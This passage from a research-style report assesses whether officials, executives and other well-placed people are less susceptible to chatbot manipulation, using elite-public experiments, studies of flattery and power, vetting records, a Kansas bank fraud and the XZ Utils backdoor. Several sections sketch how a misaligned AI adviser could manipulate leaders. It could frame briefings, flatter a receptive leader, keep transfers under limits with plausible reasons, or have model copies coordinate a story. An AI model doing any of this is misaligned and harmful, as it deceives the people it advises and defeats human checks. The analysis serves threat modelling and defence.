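gap = (elites with treatment − elites without) − (public with treatment − public without)

Suppose 40% of citizens support sanctions against a country, and 55% do after reading an argument for them. Among officials, support is 60% without the argument and 70% with it. Officials support sanctions more in both cases, but the argument raises their support by 10 points, compared with 15 for citizens, so the gap is −5 points.

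Of Kertzer's 162 gaps, 39 (24%) were statistically significant. With so many gaps, some will pass that test by luck, and after he corrected for this, 19 (11.7%) remained significant.

That doesn't prove that officials and citizens responded equally to the other 143 treatments. Officials are hard to recruit, so many of the elite samples were small. In a hypothetical experiment with 60 officials and 1,000 citizens, half of each group reads an argument on which opinion is fairly evenly divided. The argument's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 26 points to be statistically significant, even before any correction. If it moved citizens by 15 points and officials not at all, the experiment would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

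Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked how far the result depended on Kertzer's choices. They dropped 23 treatments that they didn't consider real political tests. Twelve of these came from a study of opinion pieces and measured views on subjects that the piece hadn't discussed. Dropping all 23 left the share of significant gaps at about 12%. They then averaged similar treatments within the same study to get more precise estimates. This left 90 effects, and 21 of them (23%) showed a significant gap. They concluded that Kertzer's claim still held, since most gaps were still not significant and their average size had hardly changed.

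Guntermann and Lenz's more serious worry is that most of the treatments had little effect on anyone, and a treatment that persuades nobody can't show who is harder to persuade. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. They give the total as 162 in one place and 139 in another, and these counts seem to come from the 90 averaged effects, so the share that worked was somewhere between a sixth and a third. There was a significant gap between the groups for 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites.

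The 43% is probably the better guide. In a small sample of officials, an effect has to look large to be significant, and some effects look large only by chance. These inflated estimates also tend to differ from the public's, which pushes up the 63%. The public samples were usually bigger, so this problem should affect the 43% less. But both percentages come from about 30 treatments, and Guntermann and Lenz warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

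These percentages count gaps in either direction, but the small-overlap argument depends on officials being harder to influence. Some studies in the collection give reason to doubt that they are. Helland, Monkerud and Løyning found that experienced parliamentarians did worse than students in a lobbying experiment. Rosenzweig found that citizens expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites, if anything, thought supporting it might help a candidate.

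The paired experiments therefore give little reason to think that officials are ten times harder to influence in everyday matters, but they are much weaker evidence about drastic acts. Even if an opinion piece might change a senator's mind as easily as anyone's, the share of people who would sabotage something at a chatbot's urging could still be far smaller among senators than among citizens. As the bell-curve example showed, a small difference in averages can go with a very large difference at the extreme.

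Kertzer also compared elites' and citizens' views on foreign policy, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographics. Much of the apparent difference between the groups thus came from demographics rather than from what elites had learned in office. If the same holds for susceptibility, researchers could learn something about officials by studying ordinary people of similar background, who are much easier to recruit.

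### Legislators' knowledge and judgment

Officials might resist manipulation because they know more about policy or are better at weighing evidence. Zelizer, Kirkland and Dorssom tested this in *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025). They asked legislators and a large sample of the public how various proposals would affect public finances, gave them expert research on the question, and looked at whether their opinions of the proposals reflected those effects.

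The legislators' initial beliefs were inaccurate and biased. Their beliefs became more accurate after they saw the research, but they largely resembled the public in what they knew, how they learned and how they used what they had learned. By the time they voted on bills, however, they seemed to base their decisions on accurate beliefs. Dorssom, quoted in Lincoln University of Missouri's *Dr. Elizabeth Dorssom Co-Authors Study on Lawmakers' Understanding of Public Policy Impacts* (2025), credits this more to legislative institutions and procedures than to any expertise or superior reasoning among the lawmakers.

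This is good news about legislatures, but the protection depends on where the expert research comes from. The legislators learned from correct research, and they would presumably have learned from a convincing forgery too, since nothing in the results suggests that they were better than the public at judging what they read. If an AI system wrote the research and nobody else checked it, the procedure that normally corrects legislators' mistakes could introduce new ones.

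Making decisions in a group isn't enough to prevent bias either. In three large experiments on foreign policy decisions, Kertzer and three other researchers found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Giving a group a hierarchy or more diverse members made little difference. If institutions help, it is probably by bringing in better information or requiring someone to check it.

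Politicians may even be worse than the public at some kinds of decision. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They interviewed hundreds of legislators face to face and asked thousands of citizens the same questions, on topics such as budgets and government loans, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*.

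The politicians were more inclined than citizens to persist with a failing policy because they had already spent money on it, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. They also favoured whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo. Their choices changed when the researchers described the same outcomes more negatively or positively, which is a framing effect. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* reports that this effect was larger among Canadian members of parliament than among 515 Canadian citizens. Only about 40 of the Canadian politicians answered the framing question, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

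An AI adviser could exploit all of these biases without lying. It chooses the wording of a briefing and can list its preferred option as the current policy. Sunk costs matter most when an act takes several steps. An official who has approved the first stage of a bad plan may find it harder than an ordinary person would to stop before the second.

The same biases can also protect people from influence. Someone who strongly prefers the status quo is harder to talk into a coup. If an AI system urged a minister to abandon a policy she had defended for five years, the sunk-cost fallacy would make her more likely to resist. Sheffer and colleagues' results suggest that politicians are easily persuaded to continue a course they have already begun, but this doesn't mean they are easily persuaded to start a new one.

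### Powerful people and advice

These experiments compare people who hold office with people who don't, so they can't separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) looked at power itself. They hypothesized that power makes people more confident in their own judgment, which leads them to discount advice.

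Researchers tested whether people with more power take less advice in four studies. In the first, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power and confidence at work, and their co-workers rated how willing they were to take advice. In the second, the researchers measured participants' sense of power and let them revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. In the last two, they manipulated how powerful participants felt. In all four studies, participants with more power took less advice, and confidence seemed to explain at least part of the link. In the fourth, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

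A simple formula shows why discounting advice is a mixed blessing. Let w be the weight that a person puts on an adviser's estimate:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × adviser's estimate

Suppose a minister thinks a bridge will cost $100 million, and her AI assistant falsely puts the cost at $200 million. If the weight she gives the assistant's estimate (w) is 0.3, she settles on $130 million. If power has made her more stubborn and w is 0.15, she settles on $115 million, so the lie shifts her estimate half as far. But she also benefits less from honest advice. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and equally large on average, advice reduces her typical error by about 24% when w is 0.3 and about 14% when w is 0.15.

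This is the best experimental support in this section for the small-overlap argument, and it applies directly to deference, but the support is limited. The people in the field survey were 28 years old on average and supervised about seven others, and an experiment can make people feel powerful briefly without giving them real authority. See and colleagues also acknowledge that there is reason to expect the opposite result, because powerful people pay more attention to information that serves their goals, as good advice often does.

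People also discount advice most reliably when they have already formed a view. The minister could stay near $100 million because she had a figure in mind, but she will usually have no view about the cost of a bridge until she reads the briefing. If the AI wrote the briefing, its estimate becomes her starting point, and she may then defend it against the engineer who tells her it is wrong.

Records of real decisions suggest that leaders respond to their advisers. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two other researchers studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. This may be partly because presidents call in hawks when they are already considering force. But if presidents ignored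 advice, their decisions probably wouldn't follow it so closely.

Members of Congress also seem to take advice when they believe a colleague knows more. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, describes research by Christian Fong on members who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual allies began voting with them more often, though the Center reports this change only for bills in that committee's area. Powerful people may therefore discount advice in general but follow a few sources they consider well informed. An AI adviser with a long record of being right could become one of those sources.

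### Praise and agreement

People who ignore unwelcome advice may still welcome being told that they are right. Chief executives are often told this. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) argue that chief executives with high social status among corporate leaders attract more flattery and opinion conformity (expressing agreement with someone to please them) from fellow managers and board members. Earlier research was mostly about what flattery does for the flatterer, Stern told the Kellogg School of Management (2012).

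According to Social Science Space, colleagues and close subordinates of chief executives admitted to making an average of 3.64 remarks to the executive in 12 months that slightly exaggerated his or her insight into strategy. Flattery raised the executives' opinions of their own abilities and made them less likely to change course when the company was doing badly. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that much-flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to be dismissed.

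Confidence could reconcile this result with the finding that power makes people harder to influence. Praise makes a chief executive more confident, and a more confident person gives less weight to advice. The flatterer would then gain influence partly because the executive stops listening to people who disagree.

This matters for chatbots because of their sycophancy. Colleagues each admit to about one exaggerated compliment every 100 days, and a sycophantic chatbot could easily exceed that in a single morning. It could also agree with a chief executive when no colleague is there to object. The executives' extra confidence after consulting ChatGPT about Nvidia is at least consistent with this worry.

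Park and colleagues studied human flatterers, and praise from a chatbot could have a weaker or stronger effect. An executive may suspect that a subordinate who praises her strategy wants a promotion, while a chatbot has no obvious motive. But she may also discount the chatbot's praise if she knows that it praises everyone's strategy.

Agreement also gives a manipulator less control than an order or a false report would. A system that only agrees can strengthen a leader's desire for something she already wants, such as an unwise merger, but it can't easily get her to want something new. To do that, it would have to disagree at some point or persuade her that its idea was hers. A misaligned system with many powerful users could avoid this problem by looking for one whose plans already suited it and encouraging that person. It would then need much less persuasive skill, and the leader's stubbornness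 would help keep the plan going when colleagues objected.

Park and colleagues observed leaders failing to change a strategy, which is very different from taking a drastic step. Failing to act can do great harm, for example when a chief executive ignores a safety warning, but their results provide only indirect evidence about susceptibility. The higher rate of dismissal is mildly reassuring, since it means that flattered leaders can eventually lose their leverage. However, a board would usually notice the problem only after the company had suffered.

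### Mental illness among office-holders

Selection is supposed to keep people with serious psychological vulnerabilities out of high office. If it worked very well, office-holders should be unusually healthy.

In December 2016, Poulter and colleagues invited all 650 UK members of parliament (MPs) to complete an anonymous questionnaire that screens for common mental disorders, mainly depression and anxiety (*Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons*, 2019). Only 146 (23%) did. After adjustment for age and sex, 34% of these MPs probably had such a disorder (95% confidence interval 27% to 42%). The rate among people with high incomes in a national health survey was 17% (13% to 21%).

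Taken at face value, these figures imply an R of 2 for common mental disorder, but the true value could be quite different because 504 MPs did not reply. Forty-nine of those who did had a probable disorder. If all the nonrespondents were well, the rate for all MPs would be about 7.5%, and R would be 0.44. If the nonrespondents had the same rate as the high-income group, the overall rate would be about 21%, and R would be 1.2. MPs who were struggling may have been more likely to reply because a survey about mental health interested them, or less likely because they were afraid to answer it.

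R also depends on the comparison group. Poorer people tend to have more depression and anxiety than richer ones, so comparing MPs with the whole population instead of the high-income group would probably give a lower R. The high-income group is better for testing whether political office itself is associated with poor mental health.

A clearer result is that 77% of the MPs who replied did not know how to get mental health support within Parliament. Parliament is therefore not well placed to notice when a member is unwell.

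For *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974*, Davidson, Connor and Swartz (2006) extracted accounts of symptoms from biographical sources on 37 presidents, and psychiatrists judged whether each man had met modern diagnostic criteria. They concluded that 18 of the 37 (49%) had probably had a psychiatric disorder at some point, and that 10 had shown signs of one while in office. Kessler and colleagues (2005) estimated from a national survey that about 46% of Americans have a disorder at some time in their lives. Dividing the presidents' rate by the public's gives an R of about 1.1.

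Retrospective diagnosis is a weak method. The psychiatrists could not interview the presidents and knew whom they were judging. Biographers record a president's low moods in far more detail than anyone records a farmer's, which would make presidents look less healthy, but families and staff have also hidden presidents' illnesses, which would have the opposite effect. Attitudes to drinking and grief have changed so much since 1776 that one biographer might have seen a symptom where another saw ordinary behaviour. Most of these presidents also lived long before the people in the survey, so the comparison is rough.

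Even so, neither source suggests that selection keeps mental illness out of high office. It may keep out only the illnesses that stop a person from campaigning or managing a department. Some episodes also begin after a person takes office. Calvin Coolidge, for example, was already president when his 16-year-old son died in 1924.

Common mental disorder is a poor proxy for susceptibility, though. Depression often saps the energy a drastic act would take, and an anxious official may check a strange request more carefully than a calm one. The questionnaire measures recent distress, so an MP who is sleeping badly after a hard month could screen positive without having any unusual beliefs. Psychosis and mania are much more relevant to delusion, and they are also harder to hide from voters and colleagues. R could be 2 for depression and well below 1 for psychosis in the same parliament.

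A rough calculation shows how little the British result would change the overlap, even if it were exactly right. Suppose that people with a common mental disorder are k times as likely to be susceptible as people without one, and that MPs otherwise resemble the comparison group. Then:

R = (1 + 0.34 × (k − 1)) / (1 + 0.17 × (k − 1))

R is about 1.15 if a disorder doubles the chance of being susceptible, and about 1.6 if it multiplies the chance by ten. If a disorder halves the chance, because depressed people are less likely to act, R is about 0.9. These figures assume that MPs with a disorder are as susceptible as other people who have one, but someone who can sit in Parliament while depressed may well have a milder case.

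## Do limited time, vetting and colleagues' checks protect well-placed people?

Neither the paired experiments nor the health surveys suggest that office-holders are much harder to influence than other people. The argument that the overlap is small could still hold, because it also relies on office-holders having little free time, going through background checks and working with colleagues who can refuse to go along. How much these protect a person depends on whether the danger is delusion, fraud or deference. Colleagues' checks are the hardest to judge from the outside. The best record of them failing comes from a small bank in Kansas, whose president was busy, well regarded and subject to a two-person rule.

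### How much time manipulation takes

Delusion seems to take a lot of conversation. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) cites a scientific review describing a user with no history of mental illness who spent over 300 hours with a chatbot. Someone talking for eight hours a day would reach 300 hours in about 38 days, while a minister who can spare 15 minutes a day would need more than three years.

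One case doesn't establish a minimum dose of chatbot use, though, and the long hours may be partly a symptom. Someone who is becoming manic often sleeps far less than usual, which can free four or five hours a night even with a full schedule. If people talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill, a demanding job protects them less than we would expect from counting their free hours. People can also talk to a chatbot without giving up time for anything else, as the software architect did when he talked to his smart glasses while cooking.

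Deference takes very little time to develop. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began. An official who asks a chatbot three questions a day could have ten good answers within four days. Real trust probably takes longer, but it grows through short, useful exchanges that fit between meetings. Limited time therefore protects people fairly well against delusion, but not against deference.

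### Officials who use chatbots

In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters, "Chat and I are really close lately." According to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, his forces regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and he hoped to use it more for intelligence. He also said he had been "asking and trying to build models" to help with individual decisions, including personal ones that affect his organization and its readiness.

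After the remark attracted a lot of attention, The Blaze obtained an explanation from Eighth Army's office. Its article quotes a description of Taylor as helping the Army explore how AI can strengthen decision-making, which could mean anything from a pilot project to a daily habit. We know from his own words that a general with thousands of troops consulted a chatbot about decisions and was happy to say so, but not whether he followed its advice or checked it.

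Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) treats Taylor's remark as a warning to other commanders. It focuses on morale, arguing that people automate tasks they would rather not do, so a commander who uses AI mainly for personnel matters gives subordinates the impression that they are not a priority. The title also points to the risk that a commander who has a chatbot draft a plan may never hear the objections a staff officer could have raised.

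Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. A leader who asks a chatbot what his advisers have missed depends less on any one source, unless the advisers used the same chatbot.

Institutional use has grown faster than these anecdotes suggest. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing quotes Hegseth's January 2026 promise to put leading AI models on every classified and unclassified network in the Defense Department. Rushing also says that large fractions of political staffers use AI assistants to summarize bills and prepare for debates, but gives no figure. People with access to a model don't necessarily rely on it, and a soldier who uses Grok to edit a leave request is no more manipulable than before. But access removes a barrier that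 the small-overlap argument might have depended on, that people with secrets to protect wouldn't be allowed to use these systems.

### Personal use and use by aides

Staff, rather than officials, account for much of this use. Somebody used ChatGPT to answer questions on Reddit for Rob Ashton, a candidate to lead Canada's New Democratic Party, and Rushing notes that it may have been Ashton or his staffers.

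The expected overlap counts only chatbot users, so it misses a minister who has never used a chatbot but reads daily briefings that her aides wrote with one. Because she doesn't talk to the chatbot herself, she can't develop a chatbot-linked delusion in the usual way, but she can still act on a false claim in a briefing.

An aide could protect a minister from a chatbot's false claims by checking the draft of her briefing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aide catches half of the false claims and that the minister would catch 40% of the rest if she knew a chatbot had written them. Then 30% of false claims would get through. If she instead catches only 5% of the rest because she trusts a briefing with the aide's name on it, about 48% get through, barely better than the 50% that would get through with the aide's check alone. An aide's check helps most when the minister knows which parts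 of the briefing a chatbot wrote.

Limited time makes officials more likely to turn to this kind of indirect use. The busiest people have the most aides. These aides are usually younger and less well known than the person they brief, and have probably faced less scrutiny.

### What vetting looks for

US rules list 13 subjects for officials to weigh when deciding whether to grant a security clearance. The subjects include loyalty to the United States, foreign contacts, debts, drinking, drug use, criminal conduct, psychological conditions and past handling of protected information. Investigators check records and interview both the applicant and people who know them.

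Vetting should help with some kinds of susceptibility. Heavy debt, which was associated with a higher risk of being defrauded in Anderson's survey, is one of the easier things for an investigator to find. Vetting should also catch some people at risk of delusion, though it would miss many who have not yet had a psychotic episode. It does little to detect deference, because none of the 13 subjects covers how carefully a person checks advice, and an applicant who relied on a good assistant for years might look more competent as a result.

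Screening for nuclear work is stricter. The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or control nuclear weapons. An official certifies each person after reviewing their medical and personnel records. Supervisors and doctors must then report changes that might affect reliability, such as a new prescription, heavy drinking or odd behaviour. A commander who doubts someone's reliability can suspend them from nuclear duties without proving misconduct.

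Defense Department figures for 1975 to 1977 show about 5,000 removals a year among roughly 118,000 people, or just over 4%. If everyone faced that same risk every year, about a third of a group would be removed within ten years. All of those people had passed the initial screening, so the figures show how much an organization finds when it keeps checking. The removal rate doesn't measure susceptibility, because many removals in this young force were for drug use and commanders were supposed to be quick to act.

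Vetting tends to be weakest for the people with the most leverage. The president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons, is not in the reliability program, and neither presidents nor members of Congress need a clearance to see classified information. Outside government, most people are vetted lightly or not at all. These include staff at AI companies, who are especially well placed because they use the models heavily and some can change how the models behave.

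### People who change after they are cleared

Espionage gives the longest record of vetted people who went on to do something drastic. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Its figures add up to 138 people, about two-thirds, who held a clearance when they began, 62 who held none, and nine whose status is unknown.

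Most spies would have clearances even if vetting worked well, because people without clearances rarely have secrets to sell. The totals are also small. Of those who began after 1989, 37 held clearances, or about 1.4 new cases a year in a country where several million people hold one. Vetting may keep the number down, or very few people would spy even without it. Some spies also go uncaught for a long time. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 28 years before the FBI began to look for them.

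In Myers's case, screening also failed at entry. According to Herbig, a Cuban intelligence officer recruited the couple and then told him to find a job that would give him access to secrets. He later obtained a top-secret clearance.

*A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) suggests that such concealment is less common. More often, an organization hires someone it has reason to trust, and circumstances later make spying seem reasonable or even attractive to that person. Psychologists who study espionage often describe three ingredients: a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. A background check can look for a vulnerable personality, but it can't find a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

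Harold James Nicholson had been a CIA station chief and a valued trainer of young officers. In June 1994 he began selling classified information to the Russians, and he gave them the names and assignments of every trainee he had worked with. He blamed his spying on a bitter and costly divorce. He failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, about 16 months after he started, and the FBI arrested him 13 months after that.

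The routine test worked, in the sense that it led investigators to him, but it worked slowly. How much a periodic check can do depends on how long the problem lasts. If a problem lasts D and checks come at regular intervals of T, where T is longer than D, then:

chance that a check falls during the problem = D / T

If checks come every five years, a betrayal that lasts 29 months, as Nicholson's did, has about a 48% chance of coinciding with one. For a four-week episode of illness or desperation, the chance is about 1.5%, so even a perfect check would miss nearly all such episodes.

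The US government has been shortening the interval between checks by replacing reinvestigations every five or ten years with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert an investigator when something changes. This can catch a cleared person's arrest or unpaid loans within days, but it can only catch what leaves a record. It would miss an official who has gradually stopped verifying what an assistant says. Suppose that one in five four-week episodes produces an alert, and that it arrives halfway through. Continuous vetting would then remove about 10% of the time that cleared people spend in such episodes, which is more than 1.5% but far short of the tenfold reduction that would support the small-overlap argument.

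Herbig's cases are weaker evidence about persuasion than about change, because 60% of the people who began spying after 1989 volunteered and didn't need to be persuaded. Of those who were recruited, 60% were approached by a foreign intelligence service and 40% by family or friends. The share approached by family or friends is a reason to worry about any trusted companion, though a chatbot may lack a relative's claim on someone's loyalty.

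Kremidas-Courtney argues that chatbots already have much of what a recruiter needs. They mirror how a person speaks, adapt to them, agree with them and never get bored. He says that in 2013 the CIA's training for recruiters moved from using money, ideology, compromise and ego to six principles of persuasion, such as reciprocity, authority and liking. He thinks the main limit on such influence was that a case officer could work on only one relationship at a time, and that AI has removed this limit.

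This is an opinion piece, and its evidence comes mostly from experiments on political opinions and charitable giving. Recruiting a spy also involves things a conversation doesn't provide, such as cash, a safe way to pass documents and a promise of rescue. The argument is still useful for thinking about vetting. Clearance investigators ask about foreign contacts because recruiters have so far been people, so an employee who confides in a chatbot every evening during a divorce has no contact to report.

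### A bank president's $47 million

Almost any vetting officer would have passed Shan Hanes, who ran Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, a Kansas town of about 2,000 people. The bank had $139 million in assets and lent mostly to farmers. Hanes had worked there, or at its predecessor, for 30 years. A *Sentencing Memorandum* by his lawyer, Stang (2024), lists a college average of 3.96 out of 4, testimony to both houses of Congress, the chairmanship of the Kansas Bankers Association and no criminal record.

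Hanes also knew about the danger. In 2022 he told a banking magazine that awareness of cryptocurrency was a top priority for his board (Engen, 2025, *Victim or Perpetrator?*).

Late that year someone befriended him on WhatsApp and drew him into a "pig-butchering" scam. In these scams, the victim sees large fictitious profits on a fake investment site and keeps sending money to unlock them. Hanes started with small sums of his own, but by early 2023 he was taking money from his church ($40,000) and an investment club ($10,000). He also took $60,000 from a daughter's college fund. His lawyer put his personal losses at about $1.16 million.

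In May he began wiring money out of the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) counts ten wire transfers between May 30 and July 7, 2023, totaling about $47.1 million. Prosecutors count 11, apparently because they include an earlier transfer of $5,000. The bank didn't have that much cash to spare, so it borrowed about $24 million from another bank and $21 million from a federal home loan bank.

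The transfers were easy to notice. In April of the previous year Heartland had sent 16 wires, of which only one exceeded $1 million. Each of the ten was for at least $1.4 million, and the requests named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient. The bank also had the controls that one would expect:

| Control | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wire limit | No more than $5 million per sender, cut to $3 million on June 24 | Six of the ten wires broke the limit |
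| Dual control | More than one employee to complete a wire | Staff complied |
| Suspicious activity reports | A report of insider abuse involving any amount | The chief financial officer filed one on July 24, after the last wire |
| Bank examinations | Regular reviews by state and federal examiners | The last full one, in 2022, found the controls adequate |

Dual control did not stop the wires, although a second person took part in each one, as the rule required. Those who approved them were Hanes's subordinates. Most of the bank's defence against him depended on one of these subordinates, the chief financial officer, who signed off on eight of the wires, according to Engen. The same officer was responsible for reporting suspicious activity and sat on the board.

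OIG concluded that Hanes's position in the bank and the town made employees reluctant to question him. Examiners had described him as a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022, but told OIG that this is common at small banks and not necessarily a cause for concern. An interviewee added that in such cases most of the employees involved say they were following orders.

The staff may not have understood what they were approving. Prosecutors wrote that Hanes misled various people to get the money, and a director, Jim Tucker, remembers hearing that one unusually large wire was to help a young borrower. The scammers had to deceive only Hanes, who then deceived his colleagues with the help of 30 years of goodwill that a stranger on WhatsApp would not have had.

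### The people who refused

On the morning of July 5, before the bank opened, Hanes asked Brian Mitchell to lend him $12 million for ten days and offered $1 million in return. Mitchell, a farmer and cinema owner, was a customer of the bank and had been Hanes's neighbour for years. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison* recounts the meeting as Mitchell described it. Hanes showed him an account on a phone that seemed to hold about $40 million and said he needed the loan to verify the funds. Mitchell refused and told Hanes he was in a scam.

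Mitchell was a longtime friend of Hanes but didn't owe him his job, so familiarity alone doesn't explain why the employees went along. Mitchell also wanted better evidence than the phone screen, so he told Hanes to fly to Hong Kong, where the money supposedly was, hire an interpreter and come back with a bank cheque. The scammers could make the screen show whatever they wanted, but they could not have produced the cheque.

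Mitchell's refusal protected his own money but not the bank's. Hanes told him that no bank money was involved, then had staff wire $8 million the same day and $4.4 million two days later, together about 26% of the total. Mitchell had correctly identified the fraud, but it continued because he had no power to stop the wires and, for about a week, didn't know about them.

A conversation that no policy required finally stopped Hanes. The following week, a visibly stressed bank employee told Mitchell that Hanes had been wiring money out. Mitchell spoke to a board member that night, and the board member went to a lawyer. Over several days of meetings, Hanes asked the directors to borrow $18 million more, which he said would earn $20 million and save the bank. They refused unanimously, and the bank dismissed him. On July 21 the chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve, and state regulators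 closed the bank a week later.

Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and received a 293-month sentence, according to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas in *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024). He seems to have remained partly convinced, since Mitchell says that Hanes, while awaiting sentence, told him he could have got the money back with another two months.

Hanes meets this report's definition of susceptibility, except that people, not an AI system, urged him on. But he is only one man, and we know about him in such detail because the checks failed. When a deputy refuses to sign and the boss reconsiders, the bank doesn't fail and no inspector general reviews what happened. NBC Miami notes that only five US banks failed in 2023, so thousands of others either had no one like Hanes or stopped him. We can't estimate the average value of c from this case, but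 it is much more useful for identifying what raises c.

### What determines whether a check works

Rank seems to have mattered most. If an action needs several people's approval, and they decide independently, the pass-through probability is the product of each one's chance of approving:

c = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Here r is the chance that each person refuses. Suppose a subordinate has a 5% chance of refusing the boss, and an outsider who owes the boss nothing has an 80% chance. With two subordinates, c is about 90%. Adding the outsider cuts it to 18%. The bank would need 34 subordinates to get the same result without the outsider. An organization that adds more subordinates' signatures can therefore look far better protected than it is.

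A general whose orders pass through many officers is better protected than Hanes was only if those officers would refuse. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons tries to address part of this problem by requiring that both people be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. At Heartland, the second person could probably recognize such a step but had reasons not to mention it.

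The number of steps also matters, because even weak checks should stop a long series of harmful acts. If the staff had had an independent 20% chance of refusing each wire, the chance of all ten going through would have been only about 11%. All ten did go through, which suggests either that the chance of refusal was very low or that the decisions were not independent. The second is quite likely, since an employee who has approved the first wire has a motive to believe the story behind the next. When an act takes a single step, such as leaking a file, there is only one chance for a weak check to stop it.

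A late refusal helps only if it comes fast enough to stop further transfers. The $8 million wire left within hours of Mitchell's warning, which took about a week to reach the board. OIG thinks a tiered policy, under which large wires need the board's approval, might have exposed the scheme. According to NBC Miami's list of transfers, Hanes had sent only about $3 million before he first exceeded $5 million in a day, so requiring the board's approval above that daily amount could have prevented over 90% of the loss. A $5 million daily limit without board approval for larger amounts would only have slowed him down, since he could have sent all the money in ten banking days without breaking it.

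An AI adviser might have pointed that out to him. The scammers apparently gave Hanes little help in dealing with his colleagues, and by the end he was turning up to board meetings in flip-flops and, Tucker says, "talking in circles". A system given the bank's wire policy could have kept every transfer just under the limit and written a sensible reason for each. The wires were odd enough to worry some of the staff, but a capable manipulator could partly remove that protection by making the transfers look more normal.

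Some acts can be undone after they pass every check. If v is the share of the harm that others can reverse in time, the share that remains is:

c × (1 − v)

If Hanes had made a terrible loan to a real farmer, the bank could have taken the farmer's land. The scammers instead split the cryptocurrency among many accounts at once. The government seized some of it, and in *Victims of cryptocurrency scam awarded restitution*, the US Attorney's Office reports that a judge divided millions of dollars among the investors. Engen gives the sum as $8.1 million, so v, the share recovered, was about 17%. A commander can recall troops who have not yet crossed a border, and a legislature can repeal a bad law, so v is much higher in those cases. It is close to zero for a published secret or a released pathogen.

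A checker who is free to refuse also needs information that didn't come from the manipulated person. The two lenders that financed the wires were outside Hanes's control and could have declined. But each presumably saw a sound bank drawing on its credit, and neither had reason to ask about Hong Kong. The chief financial officer saw the recipient's name on the wires but answered to Hanes. The directors had authority over Hanes, and they refused once they knew what the money was for.

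AI assistants could weaken this kind of independence without anybody giving an order. As in the countersignature example, a second signature adds little when both signers rely on the same adviser, and Hegseth's plan would give everyone in the chain of command the same few models. Having more than one model would help somewhat, because a checker could put the question to a model from another company, provided the two don't share a flaw or a goal. Rushing also suggests that governments avoid large shared memory banks, to make it harder for copies of a model working for different officials to coordinate a story.

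Mitchell suggests a simpler check that doesn't rely on a model. A colonel who doubts an urgent instruction can walk down the corridor and ask the general whether he gave it, and then how he knows.

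## Can influence reach power through people who hold no office?

Some people with leverage hold no office. One volunteer may decide what goes into software that governments run, and a president may trust an old friend more than her cabinet. Counting only office-holders misses these people, which makes q, the share of users with leverage, too small. It can also make c, the chance that a harmful act gets past the checks, look too low. A colonel can question a general because both are in the same chain of command, but the checks in a bank or an army weren't designed to cover a friend or a volunteer.

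### A volunteer with control of the code

XZ Utils is a free file-compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years Lasse Collin looked after it as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan won his trust, became a maintainer (a person with authority over the official code) and hid a backdoor in the software that would have let the attacker into other people's computers. Russ Cox reconstructs the attack, largely from public emails, in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

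Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes in October 2021. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar started complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was going nowhere, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. A second account, Dennis Ens, appeared in May. In June, Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited his ability to care about the project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to somebody else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". Jia Tan was changing the code directly by December 2022 and released the first version with the backdoor in February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution.

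Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, since their email addresses seem to have appeared nowhere else online. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes this as a widely held view. Cox thinks the pressure worked, and it may have, but Collin had already written in May, before most of the hostile emails arrived, that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. An overworked maintainer with one reliable helper might well have promoted that helper anyway. I suspect Jia Tan's 14 months of good work influenced Collin at least as much as the bullying.

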